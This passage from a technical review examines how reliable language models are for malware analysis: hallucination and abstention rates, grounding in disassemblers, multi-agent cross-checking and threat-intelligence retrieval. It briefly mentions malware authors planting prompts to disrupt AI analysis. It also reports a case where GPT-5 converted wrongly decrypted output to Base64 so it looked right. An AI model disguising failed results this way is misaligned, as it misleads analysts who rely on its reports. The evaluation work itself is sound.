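The models in that test are now old, and newer ones make far fewer errors on general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusals, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The table also includes two leading models from earlier rounds, which used easier questions.

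| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of all not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier set) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (earlier set) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds from the first model to the last, even though the questions became harder. Broader knowledge accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The share of questions that the models declined or answered partially hardly changed, and when Claude Fable 5.2 lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. In two versions of Google's Gemini 4, by contrast, wrong answers made up only 4% of replies that were not correct. The small model LFM3-1.7B reached 8% on the same measure, so a model doesn't need broad knowledge to decline questions it can't answer.

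*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a biology test similar to one with invented malware names. Researchers asked 57 models about 200 made-up species and told them they could answer "NA". In 33.6% of replies, the models assigned the nonexistent species to a "knowledge group" instead of rejecting the name. Individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, and GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" 97.5% of the time. A completely unfamiliar name is probably the easiest case, though, because a malware family that appears occasionally in the training data gives a model more material for a plausible guess.

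Asking for caution in the prompt works less well than the scoring argument might suggest. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues added a line to each SimpleQA question stating the credit for abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the credit rose. But when abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer (the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong one), all four would have scored higher by never answering.

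In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. When Moon made the same models answer everything, they were right on 35% to 61% of questions, so the line also suppressed many correct answers. Larger models may respond better to the threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), both the stated threshold and the model's own confidence helped predict when an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model would abstain.

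For malware, this suggests that a prompt should offer "unknown" as an explicit answer, and that an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" may have little effect on a small model. None of these 2026 tests covered malware, and Woo describes hallucination in security as underexplored.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Wrong answers can fall from 37% to 12% within a few model generations, and for well-documented malware, a few more generations may well make them too rare to matter. A model that has read many reports on a malware family can learn its usual behaviour, and invented technique numbers should become rarer as models improve. In the GolfSpy test, overstated evidence was already more common than invented numbers.

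The objection fails for new files. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer a model could find, whatever its size or reasoning ability. It adds that a model can still avoid false statements by abstaining. Many questions about an unknown sample are of this kind if the model has no access to the file. Searching the web or a document collection helps only if somebody has already published the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that training a model to maximise accuracy still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

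Higher accuracy also does not mean that a model's claims are supported. If a model names the right family from memory 95 times out of 100, a responder may stop checking and miss the five wrong names. Abstaining would avoid those errors but leave the responder without an answer. To say what a new program does, the model needs evidence from the program itself.

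## Grounding claims about behaviour in reverse-engineering tools

With access to a disassembler or decompiler, a model can report that a new file starts itself at login and point to the code responsible. A reader can rely on such a claim if four premises hold:

1. The tool output is true of the sample.
2. The relevant part of the output reaches the model.
3. The model reads it correctly.
4. The claim goes no further than the output.

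Each premise has failed in published tests. The failures need different remedies, because a better prompt will not correct a wrong character in a decompiler's output and a second decompiler will not stop a model from exaggerating.

### Interactive queries and fixed scripts

Reverse-engineering agents are models that choose and run tools over many steps. Most of them work on decompiled code from Ghidra or IDA Pro, according to the survey *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026). Developers connect models to such tools either through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or with a fixed script. With MCP, the model requests one item at a time and can use each answer to choose its next request. A fixed script runs the tool once, saves everything it can extract and gives the result to the model as text.

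Scripts have better coverage than a model that chooses its own queries. *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, from the security company SentinelOne, points out that a model may miss a decryption routine because it never looks up which code uses a certain constant. SentinelOne's system for analysing Mac malware therefore uses scripts to extract all strings, imports, function signatures and cross-references, which record where the program uses each function or piece of data.

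The model still has to find what matters in the export. Bukhteyev (2025), in *Beating XLoader at Speed*, gave GPT-5 a full IDA Pro export of XLoader, an infostealer that keeps most of its code encrypted. XLoader has two functions that decode its hidden calls to Windows. GPT-5 pointed to one of them in its first session and only the other in a later session, but the input had also changed because Bukhteyev had decrypted more of the code. A saved export lets another analyst start from the same evidence, but the model's answer can still change.

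Interactive requests add up quickly. Talos used MCP to analyse a small IcedID malware sample with 37 functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out 519 tasks for three prompts, which took 33 minutes and cost $17.24. The local model Devstral had no usage fee, but it completed only 159 tasks in 87 minutes, and the researchers had to repeat one prompt until the model had covered every function. SentinelOne estimates that analysing a function typically takes 15 to 50 requests. A script avoids the back-and-forth, but a single export from IDA Pro can exceed 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which providers usually charge.

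MCP also lets the model control a debugger, which is a clear advantage. GPT-5 needed 39 minutes to work out how to unpack the XLoader sample, and it spent 30 of them working from the export alone. In the other nine it made 39 MCP requests, mainly to read two decryption keys from the running program's memory. An export of the packed file could not have shown those keys directly.

Giving a model live tools also creates a risk that it will run the malware. Apvrille and Nakov (2025), in *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*, tested r2ai, an extension that connects models to the open-source disassembler radare2 and asks the analyst to approve each command. During one analysis, a command the model proposed would have started a debugging session and run the malware on the analyst's own computer.

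### When the tool output is wrong

For a sample of SysJoker, a Mac backdoor, radare2 gave the path on the attacker's server as `/api/req_res`, while Ghidra gave `/api/req/res`, which is what the file contains. A defender who searched web logs for radare2's version would find nothing. In a trial by the security company G DATA, a model mistook a tool's own web address for a suspicious domain.

The choice of tool can also change the verdict on a whole program. Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, compiled 50 harmless utilities and 50 malicious programs, then decompiled every file with both Ghidra and RetDec, another free decompiler. Five inexpensive models classified each program using the output of one decompiler or both. The table gives their F1 scores in per cent, where F1 is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R.

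| Model | Ghidra | RetDec | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-35B-A3B | 79.5 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0 | 81.0 | 88.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75.0 | 73.4 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8 | 61.1 | 79.5 |

Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 mini scored more than ten points lower with RetDec's output than with Ghidra's on the same programs. Four of the five models did best with both outputs, mainly because they missed less malware. Part of that gain may come from the two-output prompt, which included an instruction to call a program malicious if either output gave convincing evidence. That rule alone makes a malicious verdict more likely.

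Sometimes a tool produces nothing usable. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, tried to load a 50-megabyte web server written in Go. Ghidra took 40 minutes and still returned incorrect data, while IDA Pro produced usable code in five minutes. An outright failure is dangerous if the software doesn't report it to the model. SentinelOne's early scripts printed "Analysis complete" even when a tool had failed to open the file, and the model then produced nonsensical findings from the empty output. The developers changed the scripts to stop and report the error.

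### Four tools that check each other

SentinelOne's researchers built their system to exploit disagreements between tools. Radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro each have their own agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A coordinating agent, running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, passes the findings from one agent to the next.

The radare2 agent goes first and lists its findings in a shared document. The Ghidra agent receives that document together with Ghidra's output, checks the claims and adds its own. The Binary Ninja and IDA Pro agents then do the same. Each agent has instructions to be highly sceptical of the others and must mark every finding AGREE or DISAGREE. If it rejects a claim, it records the claim and the reason in a separate table that later agents can see.

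A second round of review uses a different order, in which the Ghidra agent reviews IDA Pro's claims, the Binary Ninja agent reviews Ghidra's, and the IDA Pro agent gives the final verdict. The agents now read only the shared document and the disputed claims, which cut one agent's token use by more than half, to about 44,000. A separate agent, also running on Opus, then writes the report and must attach a code address and a piece of decompiled code to every capability it lists. Using the stronger model for coordination and writing costs 30% to 50% more than running the cheaper one throughout.

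Comparing radare2 and Ghidra exposed the wrong SysJoker path. In another test, the Binary Ninja agent reported that a program accepted a "download" command. The second round rejected the claim because the program recognises only "exe" and "cmd", and "download" was an artefact of Binary Ninja's intermediate code. The review also stopped the system from reporting ordinary text from Go's standard library as an attacker's address on the Tor network.

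Agreement between tools is not always the right test of a finding. In a sample of WizardUpdate, only the Ghidra agent found a set of disguised strings at first, so a simple majority vote would have discarded a true finding. The other agents confirmed the strings after the coordinator asked specifically whether Ghidra was right.

All four tool agents use the same model and read each other's conclusions, so an error in the model's reasoning could survive every review. The individual cases SentinelOne describes show that the method can catch artefacts, but not how often it does. SentinelOne does not report how many false claims reached the final reports or how many true ones the agents rejected.

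### Code the model never sees

Compiled programs are often too large for a model to read at once. Alina, malware that steals card data from shop tills, has 121 functions in its source code but 4,474 once compiled, because the compiler and software libraries add their own. An agent has to pick a few functions to examine, and a function's purpose may not be clear in isolation.

*Data staging* (T1074) means gathering data in one place before sending it out. In *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, Xuan and colleagues gave a model a function that collects browser cookies and writes them to a file, and asked whether the function matched this technique. The model answered no, because nothing in the function sent the file anywhere. That was true of the function, but identifying the technique required the surrounding code.

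Omissions are hard to notice in a finished report. Apvrille and Nakov found that they were frequent with every model they tried. When GPT-4 reconstructed the source code of the Linux malware Devura, it left out the network connection and argument handling, among other things. The only remedy they found was to ask again with a more precise question.

### Misreading the output

Grabowski and colleagues tested how well models read tool output by adding backdoors to open-source server programs. The models had Ghidra and radare2, but no source code, and in most tasks had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor. In one program, the researchers added seven lines that run any command arriving in a certain field of a network packet. They report that Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the line that runs the command, but classified this as probably the program's normal feature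 for running scripts and moved on without checking where the command came from.

Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake. It reported that a setting for how long the server stores data let an attacker run commands, citing a function address and a memory offset as evidence. The source code shows that the program reads the setting as a number and never executes it. On the clean programs in the test, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time.

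The best model found 49% of the backdoors. In a later version of the ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms, so a model can avoid inventing backdoors without missing many more real ones. The ranking excludes models released in late 2026, which may do considerably better.

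Apvrille and Nakov's study better shows how such errors affect everyday work. They used r2ai, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and a Mistral model, on recent malware for Linux and internet-connected devices. For three samples, they compared their results with published reports by analysts who had worked without AI, and rated the overall quality out of five.

| Sample | Quality without AI | Quality with AI | Time without AI | Time with AI |
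|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devura | 3 | 4 | 3–4 days | 2 days |
| Goldoon | 4 | 4 | 4–5 days | 2–4 days |
| RudeDevil | 5 | 5 | 5–6 days | 3–4 days |

The researchers estimated the times from their own experience and warn that each could be off by a day. They did not know how long the original analysts had taken. They also judged the quality themselves, so the table is better evidence that such a tool can help an experienced analyst than of how much it helps. The automatic mode, in which the model chooses its own commands, cost about $7 to $10 a day.

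The time with AI includes correcting the model's mistakes. Goldoon downloads a file whose name is the encrypted form of the processor type, but the model reported the unencrypted name, which would have been the more natural design. In a sample of Sshdinjector, the model described separate commands for uploading and downloading files, but the malware has a single command that does both. The analyst noticed this error because the model's answers to different questions were inconsistent, and then checked the machine code. Apvrille and Nakov conclude that the AI needs constant guidance from an experienced analyst.

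### Noisy data or weak reasoning

SentinelOne's researchers argue that the main problem is data quality, more than the model's ability to reason about the data. Efe and Raina's results partly support this, since the same model gave different verdicts on the same program when only the decompiler changed.

Other evidence suggests that using these tools is not enough on its own. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, each with a secret text to recover from a program, and scored every attempt on how far it got through the usual stages of an analysis. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, 82% of failed attempts exposed the program's structure with a disassembler or decompiler, compared with 64% of successful ones. But only 46% of failed attempts recognised the program's central algorithm, compared with 76% of successful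 ones, and 19% worked out what input the program required, compared with 49%.

Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle made little difference. With the larger budget, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14% of the puzzles it had failed, and GPT-5 solved 10% of its own. Benkraouda and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lacked skill rather than time or money. But they did not vary the tools, and some of the failed attempts may have started from poor decompiler output. The backdoor test is clearer on this point, because Grabowski and colleagues left out the Go programs that their tools could not handle, and the best model still missed half the backdoors.

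None of these tests measures how many wrong claims come from each cause. Noise probably does the most harm to claims about exact details, such as paths and domains, where one wrong character makes the claim false. For behaviour that depends on several functions, reasoning is probably the larger problem, and cleaner output will help less.

### Claims that go further than the code

A model can understand code and still overstate what it does. In the Sshdinjector sample, one function prints the computer's MAC address (the hardware identifier of its network card), but the model reported "MAC address manipulation code".

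Models can make the same mistake when mapping code to attack techniques. Xuan and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a function that removes hooks, the interception points that security software places in Windows libraries. The model correctly identified T1562, impairing defences, but added four techniques that did not apply. One was T1070, indicator removal, which covers deleting the traces of an attack. When the researchers supplied the definition of T1070 and asked whether it applied, the model still answered yes. It cited the function's name, `unhookModuleExports`, as strong evidence, but that name was not in the compiled file. A language model had guessed it earlier to make the code easier to read.

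Xuan and colleagues' agent, TTPDetect, analyses a program in three steps. It first gives the functions readable names and short summaries, starting with those that call no others. Next, a text-similarity search proposes functions that might match each technique, and a model discards the clearly implausible ones. On real malware, this removed 86% of the proposed function-technique pairs. Finally, the agent reads callers and called functions until it has enough context, and compares the code with a checklist for the technique. A model prepares these checklists in advance from ATT&CK, listing what each technique requires, what it resembles and how to tell them apart.

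To test the agent on functions with known techniques, the researchers took 18 malware projects whose source code had leaked, labelled the functions by hand and compiled them without their original names. The test covered 181 functions and 14 techniques, or 2,534 yes-or-no decisions. The table shows precision and recall, averaged across the techniques, in per cent.

| System | Precision | Recall |
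|---|---|---|
| Model with decompiled code only | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| Model with added names and summaries | 82.9 | 75.0 |
| TTPDetect without reading related functions | 85.4 | 74.3 |
| TTPDetect without checklists | 77.8 | 86.6 |
| TTPDetect | 93.3 | 93.8 |

Reading related functions mainly raised recall, because it gave the model evidence it would otherwise have missed. The checklists mainly raised precision by stopping the model from assigning techniques that didn't fit the evidence, so an agent needs both. Qian and colleagues, who also tested Malaika without its program-analysis tools, similarly concluded that its different kinds of grounding complement each other.

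The model matters as well. With GPT-4o in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TTPDetect's precision fell to 76.4% and its recall to 74.5%.

Precision was somewhat lower on complete programs. Across eight real malware files, the agent reported 95 techniques, and human checkers confirmed 83, or 87%. Nobody had a full list of the techniques in those files, so recall is unknown. In the function test, the agent's precision was lowest on T1547 (starting a program at boot or login), at 62.5%. It sometimes used that label for code that schedules a task to run at login, which ATT&CK lists separately as T1053. That distinction also matters for updchk.exe.

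### Tying a claim to an address

Bukhteyev found that GPT-5 sometimes guessed values that were not in the export, such as encryption keys that XLoader computes only while running. Once, when a wrong key produced unreadable text, GPT-5 converted the result to Base64 so that it looked right. He added a rule to the prompt that required the model to quote the relevant line and its address for every specific number or algorithm, or else mark the claim "UNPROVEN" and propose a way to test it. If the model could not find a value, it had to report where it had looked.

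The same rule applies to updchk.exe. The strings and imports could not establish that the program starts itself at login. Suppose a decompiler now shows the lines below, which are invented, like the program. The Windows function `GetModuleFileNameA` returns the program's own path, and `RegOpenKeyExA` opens a registry key.

| Address | Decompiled code |
|---|---|
| 0x401088 | `if (IsDebuggerPresent() == 0) sub_401200();` |
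| 0x401210 | `GetModuleFileNameA(0, path, 260);` |
| 0x401226 | `RegOpenKeyExA(HKEY_CURRENT_USER, "Software\\Microsoft\\Windows\\CurrentVersion\\Run", 0, KEY_SET_VALUE, &key);` |
| 0x40124A | `RegSetValueExA(key, "UpdChk", 0, REG_SZ, path, strlen(path) + 1);` |

A model could report: "If it detects no debugger, updchk.exe writes its own path under the current user's Run key (call at 0x40124A, in a function called from 0x401088)." An analyst can now check all four premises. The analyst can compare the line at 0x40124A with the machine code or a second decompiler's output. The model must also be given the line at 0x401088, or its report will leave out the condition. To read the code correctly, it must trace `path` and `key` back to the earlier calls. The claim goes no further than the output supports, because it describes what the code will do under a stated condition and does not assert that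 the code has done this on any computer.

The code also supports the label T1547.001, since that entry covers Run keys and the program does not schedule a task. It is still unclear whether the program is malicious.

A claim that cites an address is easy to check but can still be false, so a person or another program has to look at the code. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave an address for a backdoor that did not exist.

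### What static evidence leaves out

A file can contain code that never runs, such as library functions that the program does not use, and a model may report what this code does as a capability of the malware. Cross-references help to identify such dead code. In one of Grabowski and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 found a function that ran commands from a hidden field in web requests, then used radare2 to confirm that the main program called it. Finding no direct call is weaker evidence that a function is unused, because a program can reach a function through an address that it computes while running.

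Packing hides the real program from static tools. Apvrille and Nakov found that the models of early 2025 could not unpack even UPX, a common and well-documented packer, so an analyst had to unpack the file first. By November 2025, GPT-5 had written a working unpacker for one XLoader sample after reading the keys from memory. The script failed on other versions of XLoader until Bukhteyev adjusted it by hand.

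Even after unpacking, much of the code may remain encrypted. XLoader decrypts many of its functions just before it uses them and encrypts them again afterwards. Bukhteyev and GPT-5 identified three different encryption schemes and recovered 101 functions. The recovery took four passes because some functions contained the keys to others. GPT-5 missed the second scheme until Bukhteyev pointed out that some functions did not begin with the usual instructions. A model given only the first export could have described the decryption code accurately, but it would have had almost no evidence of what the malware does.

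Other code is not in the file. A small downloader may fetch its main component from a server, in which case an analyst can tell from the file only that it downloads and runs something. To find out what it runs, the analyst has to obtain the component or observe the program while it runs. Even when the file is complete, a model's connection to a static analysis tool can be too limited. In *Examining the Capabilities of GhidraMCP and Claude LLM for Reverse Engineering Malware*, researchers had to run or modify several practice programs themselves because Claude could not do so through its connection to Ghidra.

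Markovic (2026) reports in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that malware authors now also plant text in their code to disrupt analysis by AI.

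## Retrieving curated threat intelligence

The code of updchk.exe can show that it contacts 203.0.113.45, but not whether another company has already analysed it. Retrieval can supply this information if the search finds a relevant passage and the model reads it correctly, though the passage may be wrong.

### From documents to a cited answer

A retrieval system starts by splitting its documents into chunks, since a whole collection would not fit in a prompt. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal, 2026) cuts reports into chunks of 600 words that overlap by 80, so that a sentence at the end of one chunk also appears in the next. *CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a threat-intelligence database for AI agents, uses much shorter chunks of 200 to 900 characters. Short chunks allow precise citations, but a chunk that describes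 a behaviour may lack the malware's name if the report gave it in an earlier paragraph.

The system then searches the chunks in two ways. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, ranks chunks higher when they contain words from the query, especially rare ones. It works well for exact identifiers such as hashes and CVE numbers. Vector search uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "steals passwords" with "credential theft", but it works poorly for hashes because they have no meaning to compare.

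Each search produces a ranking, and reciprocal-rank fusion merges them. An entry v gets a score from every list L that contains it:

RRF(v) = Σ 1/(k + rank_L(v))

Cheng, Fu and colleagues set k to 60. Suppose an agent searches ATT&CK for "writes its own path under the Run key to start at login". The ranks below are invented.

| ATT&CK entry | Vector rank | Keyword rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
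| T1547.001, Run keys | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 |
| T1053.005, scheduled task | 1 | 5 | 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318 |
| T1547.004, Winlogon helper | not found | 2 | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The formula uses only ranks because the raw scores of the two searches are on different scales. With k at 60, first place scores only 15% more than tenth, so agreement between the lists matters more than a top position in one. Any entry among the first 61 in both lists scores higher than an entry that is first in one list and missing from the other. This is a drawback when searching for a hash, because the only report that contains it could rank below several that loosely resemble the question. The CortexCTI database avoids this by letting an agent look up an identifier directly or require every result to contain certain words.

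Some systems add re-ranking, in which a second model reads the question with each shortlisted chunk and reorders the list. Re-ranking cannot recover a chunk that the first search missed. Cheng, Fu and colleagues had gpt-5.4 choose the best five of up to 15 keyword results. For questions about research papers, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five rose from 41% to 60%, though the answers did not clearly improve. For security alerts, the share fell from 45% to 38%.

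Finally, the model receives the question and the top chunks and writes an answer that cites them. The CortexCTI database stores the report and the exact start and end of every chunk, and a program checks that the stored text matches the original. This check proves that a quotation is genuine, but the quotation may still not support the claim. While building the database, gpt-5.4-mini labelled passages with ATT&CK techniques, and on a test set only 61% of its labels were correct. Of its 63 wrong labels, 35% named a neighbouring technique, 24% were on passages that deserved no label, and 11% were on passages that described something defenders do.

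Readers may not notice such errors because, as *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns, they can take a citation as proof of correctness. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found only one measured hallucination rate for systems that investigate public sources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 4%, and 96% of its citations were accurate, but it was working with a private, curated collection, which the survey calls favourable conditions.

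### What makes a source curated

A source is curated if a known organisation selects and checks the entries, records where they came from and corrects mistakes. Many collections mix curated and other material. *IntellBot* (Arikkat, M. and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that drew on 445 security books found through GitHub, 2,002 reports on attacker groups, 7,989 scan records for malicious files, an official vulnerability database and thousands of blog posts. A similarity search can rank a blog post above an official record if the post's wording is closer to the question. The researchers judged answers largely by their similarity to human answers, a measure that would hardly change if one digit of a hash were wrong.

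The main sources for malware claims have different strengths.

| Source | Authority | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | MITRE's editors, working from published reports | Behaviour of 971 programs and 182 groups, without hashes or addresses | Major versions in April and October 2026, each dependent on earlier reports |
| Vulnerability catalogues | Organisations that register flaws, and NIST, which adds details | Software flaws, including those malware exploits, but not malware itself | Some entries may never receive details |
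| Vendor reports | Analysts who may have the sample and the victim's logs | What the company saw and chose to publish | Often the first account of new malware |

ATT&CK grows slowly compared with malware. Between the April and October versions, MITRE's count of malicious programs and tools rose from 949 to 971. A program that appeared last week is very unlikely to have an entry. An entry's evidence also comes entirely from the reports it cites. GolfSpy's entry relies on one Trend Micro report, so citing both the entry and the report would not give a reader two independent sources.

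The vulnerability catalogues have become less complete. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to try to add details such as severity scores and affected products to every CVE. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency could not keep up even though it processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised only certain flaws, and it has moved its backlog of older entries into a "Not Scheduled" category. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) gives the priorities as flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in federal systems and flaws in critical software. The first group covers many of the flaws that malware uses, but when attackers have just begun to exploit a flaw, a retrieval system may find only an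 entry without these details.

A local copy of a good source can also go out of date. Cheng, Fu and colleagues published their database in August 2026, and its instructions for labelling techniques refer to 14 ATT&CK tactics, the broad categories that group techniques. ATT&CK has had 15 since April. The instructions also recommend T1562.001 for disabling security tools, although the April version reorganised T1562, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*. Elastic's software no longer lets users assign labels from older versions. The researchers froze their copy so that others could repeat their results. A team that does the same should state the version next to each label.

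### The CTIConnect benchmark

*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much retrieval helps models answer 1,860 expert-checked questions across nine tasks. In four tasks (1,139 questions), the model must link an entry in one catalogue to an entry in another, for example a CVE to the general type of weakness behind it. The answers come from official links between the catalogues. In two tasks (380 questions), the model must identify which catalogue entries a passage from a threat report describes. In the other three (341 questions), it must combine several reports on the same campaign, attacker group or malware family.

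Ten models answered a subset of 691 questions under up to three conditions. In the closed-book condition, they answered from memory. Plain retrieval ran a vector search on the question as written and gave the model the closest results, typically five. Fitted retrieval adapted the search to the task. For linking, the model first rewrote the question in the vocabulary of the target catalogue. For report passages, it split the text into separate behaviours, rewrote each in catalogue terms and searched for it. For combining reports, the system matched the known aliases of groups, malware and campaigns, then searched by name. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1. The first six rows are F1 scores, and GPT-4 graded the last three.

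| Task | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | Fitted retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw to weakness type | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Weakness type to software flaw | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Attack pattern to ATT&CK technique | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Weakness type to attack pattern | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Report passage to ATT&CK techniques | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Report passage to weakness types | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
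| Timeline of a campaign | not tested | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Profile of an attacker group | not tested | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| History of a malware family | not tested | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The three retested models scored 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points lower on the full set of questions. None of the questions came with a malware sample, whereas Qian and colleagues provided samples when they tested Malaika with retrieval switched off.

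The gain on linking is very large, as expected when the answer is an arbitrary number that the catalogue records, but its exact size is less certain. In the paper's breakdown by date, plain retrieval scores between 0.97 and 1.00 on the first two tasks, which contradicts the 0.67 and 0.61 above. A later test with gpt-5.4 on 150 of the questions supports the lower figures, with plain retrieval averaging 0.70 on linking and fitted retrieval 0.93.

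Similarity search is also an indirect method for these tasks, because the catalogues already contain the links. In one question from the CortexCTI study, an agent with ordinary file search found the right CVE immediately, but then switched to an unrelated one and gave the wrong weakness type. An agent that could follow the recorded link answered correctly. Across the 150 questions, adding search tools to the ordinary agent raised its linking score only from 0.51 to 0.54, while letting it follow links raised the score to 0.74.

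### Why retrieval can make a good model worse

Plain retrieval did not help on average when models mapped report passages to ATT&CK techniques. Five of the ten models scored lower with retrieval than from memory, four scored higher and one stayed the same. GPT-5's score fell the most, from 0.83 to 0.74.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues explain the drop by the form of the answer. The model has to list techniques, so every wrong one it takes from the search results lowers its precision. Suppose a passage describes five techniques and the model lists five from memory, four of them correct, for an F1 score of 0.80. If it then adds two wrong ones from the search results, its recall stays the same, but its precision falls from 80% to 57% and its F1 score to 0.67. A model that does poorly from memory has less to lose. Phi-4's score, for example, rose from 0.31 to 0.38.

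The search returns so many wrong entries because reports and catalogues use different words. A report may describe how attackers "harvested credentials from memory", while ATT&CK's entry T1003.001 is titled "LSASS Memory", after the Windows process that holds the credentials. A passage may also describe several behaviours, which its vector then blends. The researchers found that the question was more similar to the top result than to the correct entry, by 0.06 for linking and 0.31 for report passages. For report passages, the correct entry ranked 6.5 on average, so it was often missing from the top five results.

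Splitting the passage and rewriting each behaviour in ATT&CK's vocabulary raised GPT-5's score to 0.90. This step helped other models less, because each model does its own splitting and rewriting. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.57, below the 0.63 it scored from memory. On the other passage task, mapping to weakness types, five models did worse with fitted retrieval than with plain retrieval.

GPT-5's scores are uncertain, partly because the technique task had only 60 passages in the subset. In the later test, gpt-5.4 averaged 0.61 over the two passage tasks with the same fitted method, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5. A newer model from the same company is unlikely to be that much worse, so differences in the set-up or the choice of questions probably affected the scores. The benchmark paper also states that splitting raised precision from 34.2% to 71.8%. With 34.2% precision, F1 can't exceed 0.51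 even with perfect recall, so that figure can't describe the average result for plain retrieval in the table, where F1 is higher.

General improvements to search close part of the gap between plain and fitted retrieval. With GPT-4o, plain retrieval averaged 0.61 for report passages. Re-ranking 50 candidates raised this to 0.62, letting the model refine its search over up to three rounds raised it to 0.64, and fitted retrieval reached 0.66. For linking, the figures were 0.68 for plain retrieval, 0.71 with re-ranking, 0.73 with repeated searches and 0.98 with fitted retrieval. Most of the improvement in linking therefore depends on rewriting the question, as fitted retrieval does, but repeated searches achieve more than half of the small improvement for report passages.

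### When the passage is right or wrong

A model can answer incorrectly even when retrieval finds the right evidence. Cheng, Liu and colleagues examined 100 selected questions and separated the cases by whether retrieval had found the right evidence. When it had, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89%, while Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 scored 61%. With the wrong evidence, GPT-5 scored 42% and Llama 3 8B scored 18%.

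GPT-5's 42% is a strength on a benchmark, but it creates a problem for a malware report. The model answered from memory, yet the retrieved passage cited with the answer appears to be its source, so a true but unsupported claim looks supported.

Newer models may use retrieved passages better. On the history of malware families, GPT-5 scored 0.36 with plain retrieval and 0.39 with fitted retrieval in the original test. In the CortexCTI study, gpt-5.4 scored 0.79 on this task with ordinary file search and 0.81 with the database. Different models graded the answers in the two studies, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Within the CortexCTI study, the database added almost nothing on this task for a strong model that could search and read the reports itself.

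### Prompt rules and the choice of retrieval method

Kabra and colleagues compared three ways to retrieve material from a threat report before a model writes a hunting plan, a set of searches a security team can run on its own logs. Plain retrieval took the eight most similar chunks. The other two used Microsoft's GraphRAG, in which a model first extracts entities, such as malware and domains, and the relationships between them. Its local search gathers the material around the entities closest to the question, while its global search combines summaries of groups of entities. gpt-oss-20b wrote all the plans.

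The researchers first used a basic prompt and then one with five stricter rules. Every indicator had to appear word for word in the report, and the model had to leave out anything it could not find there. Each search had to use real log fields. Each ATT&CK label needed a quotation from the report, a search and a note on harmless activity that might match. The model also had to rate how hard each clue would be for attackers to change, and put behaviour ahead of addresses and hashes. The table gives scores out of 100 for runs on a report about the Russian group APT28, including two from a wider test.

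| Retrieval method | Basic prompt | Stricter prompt | Wider test, run 1 | Wider test, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local search | 6 | 80 | 71 | 43 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 24 | 79 | 76 | 16 |
| Plain retrieval | 23 | 78 | 83 | 68 |

The stricter prompt added 55 to 74 points, while the three methods ended up within two points of each other. Plain retrieval did best on five of the nine reports and GraphRAG on the other four, based on the better of two runs.

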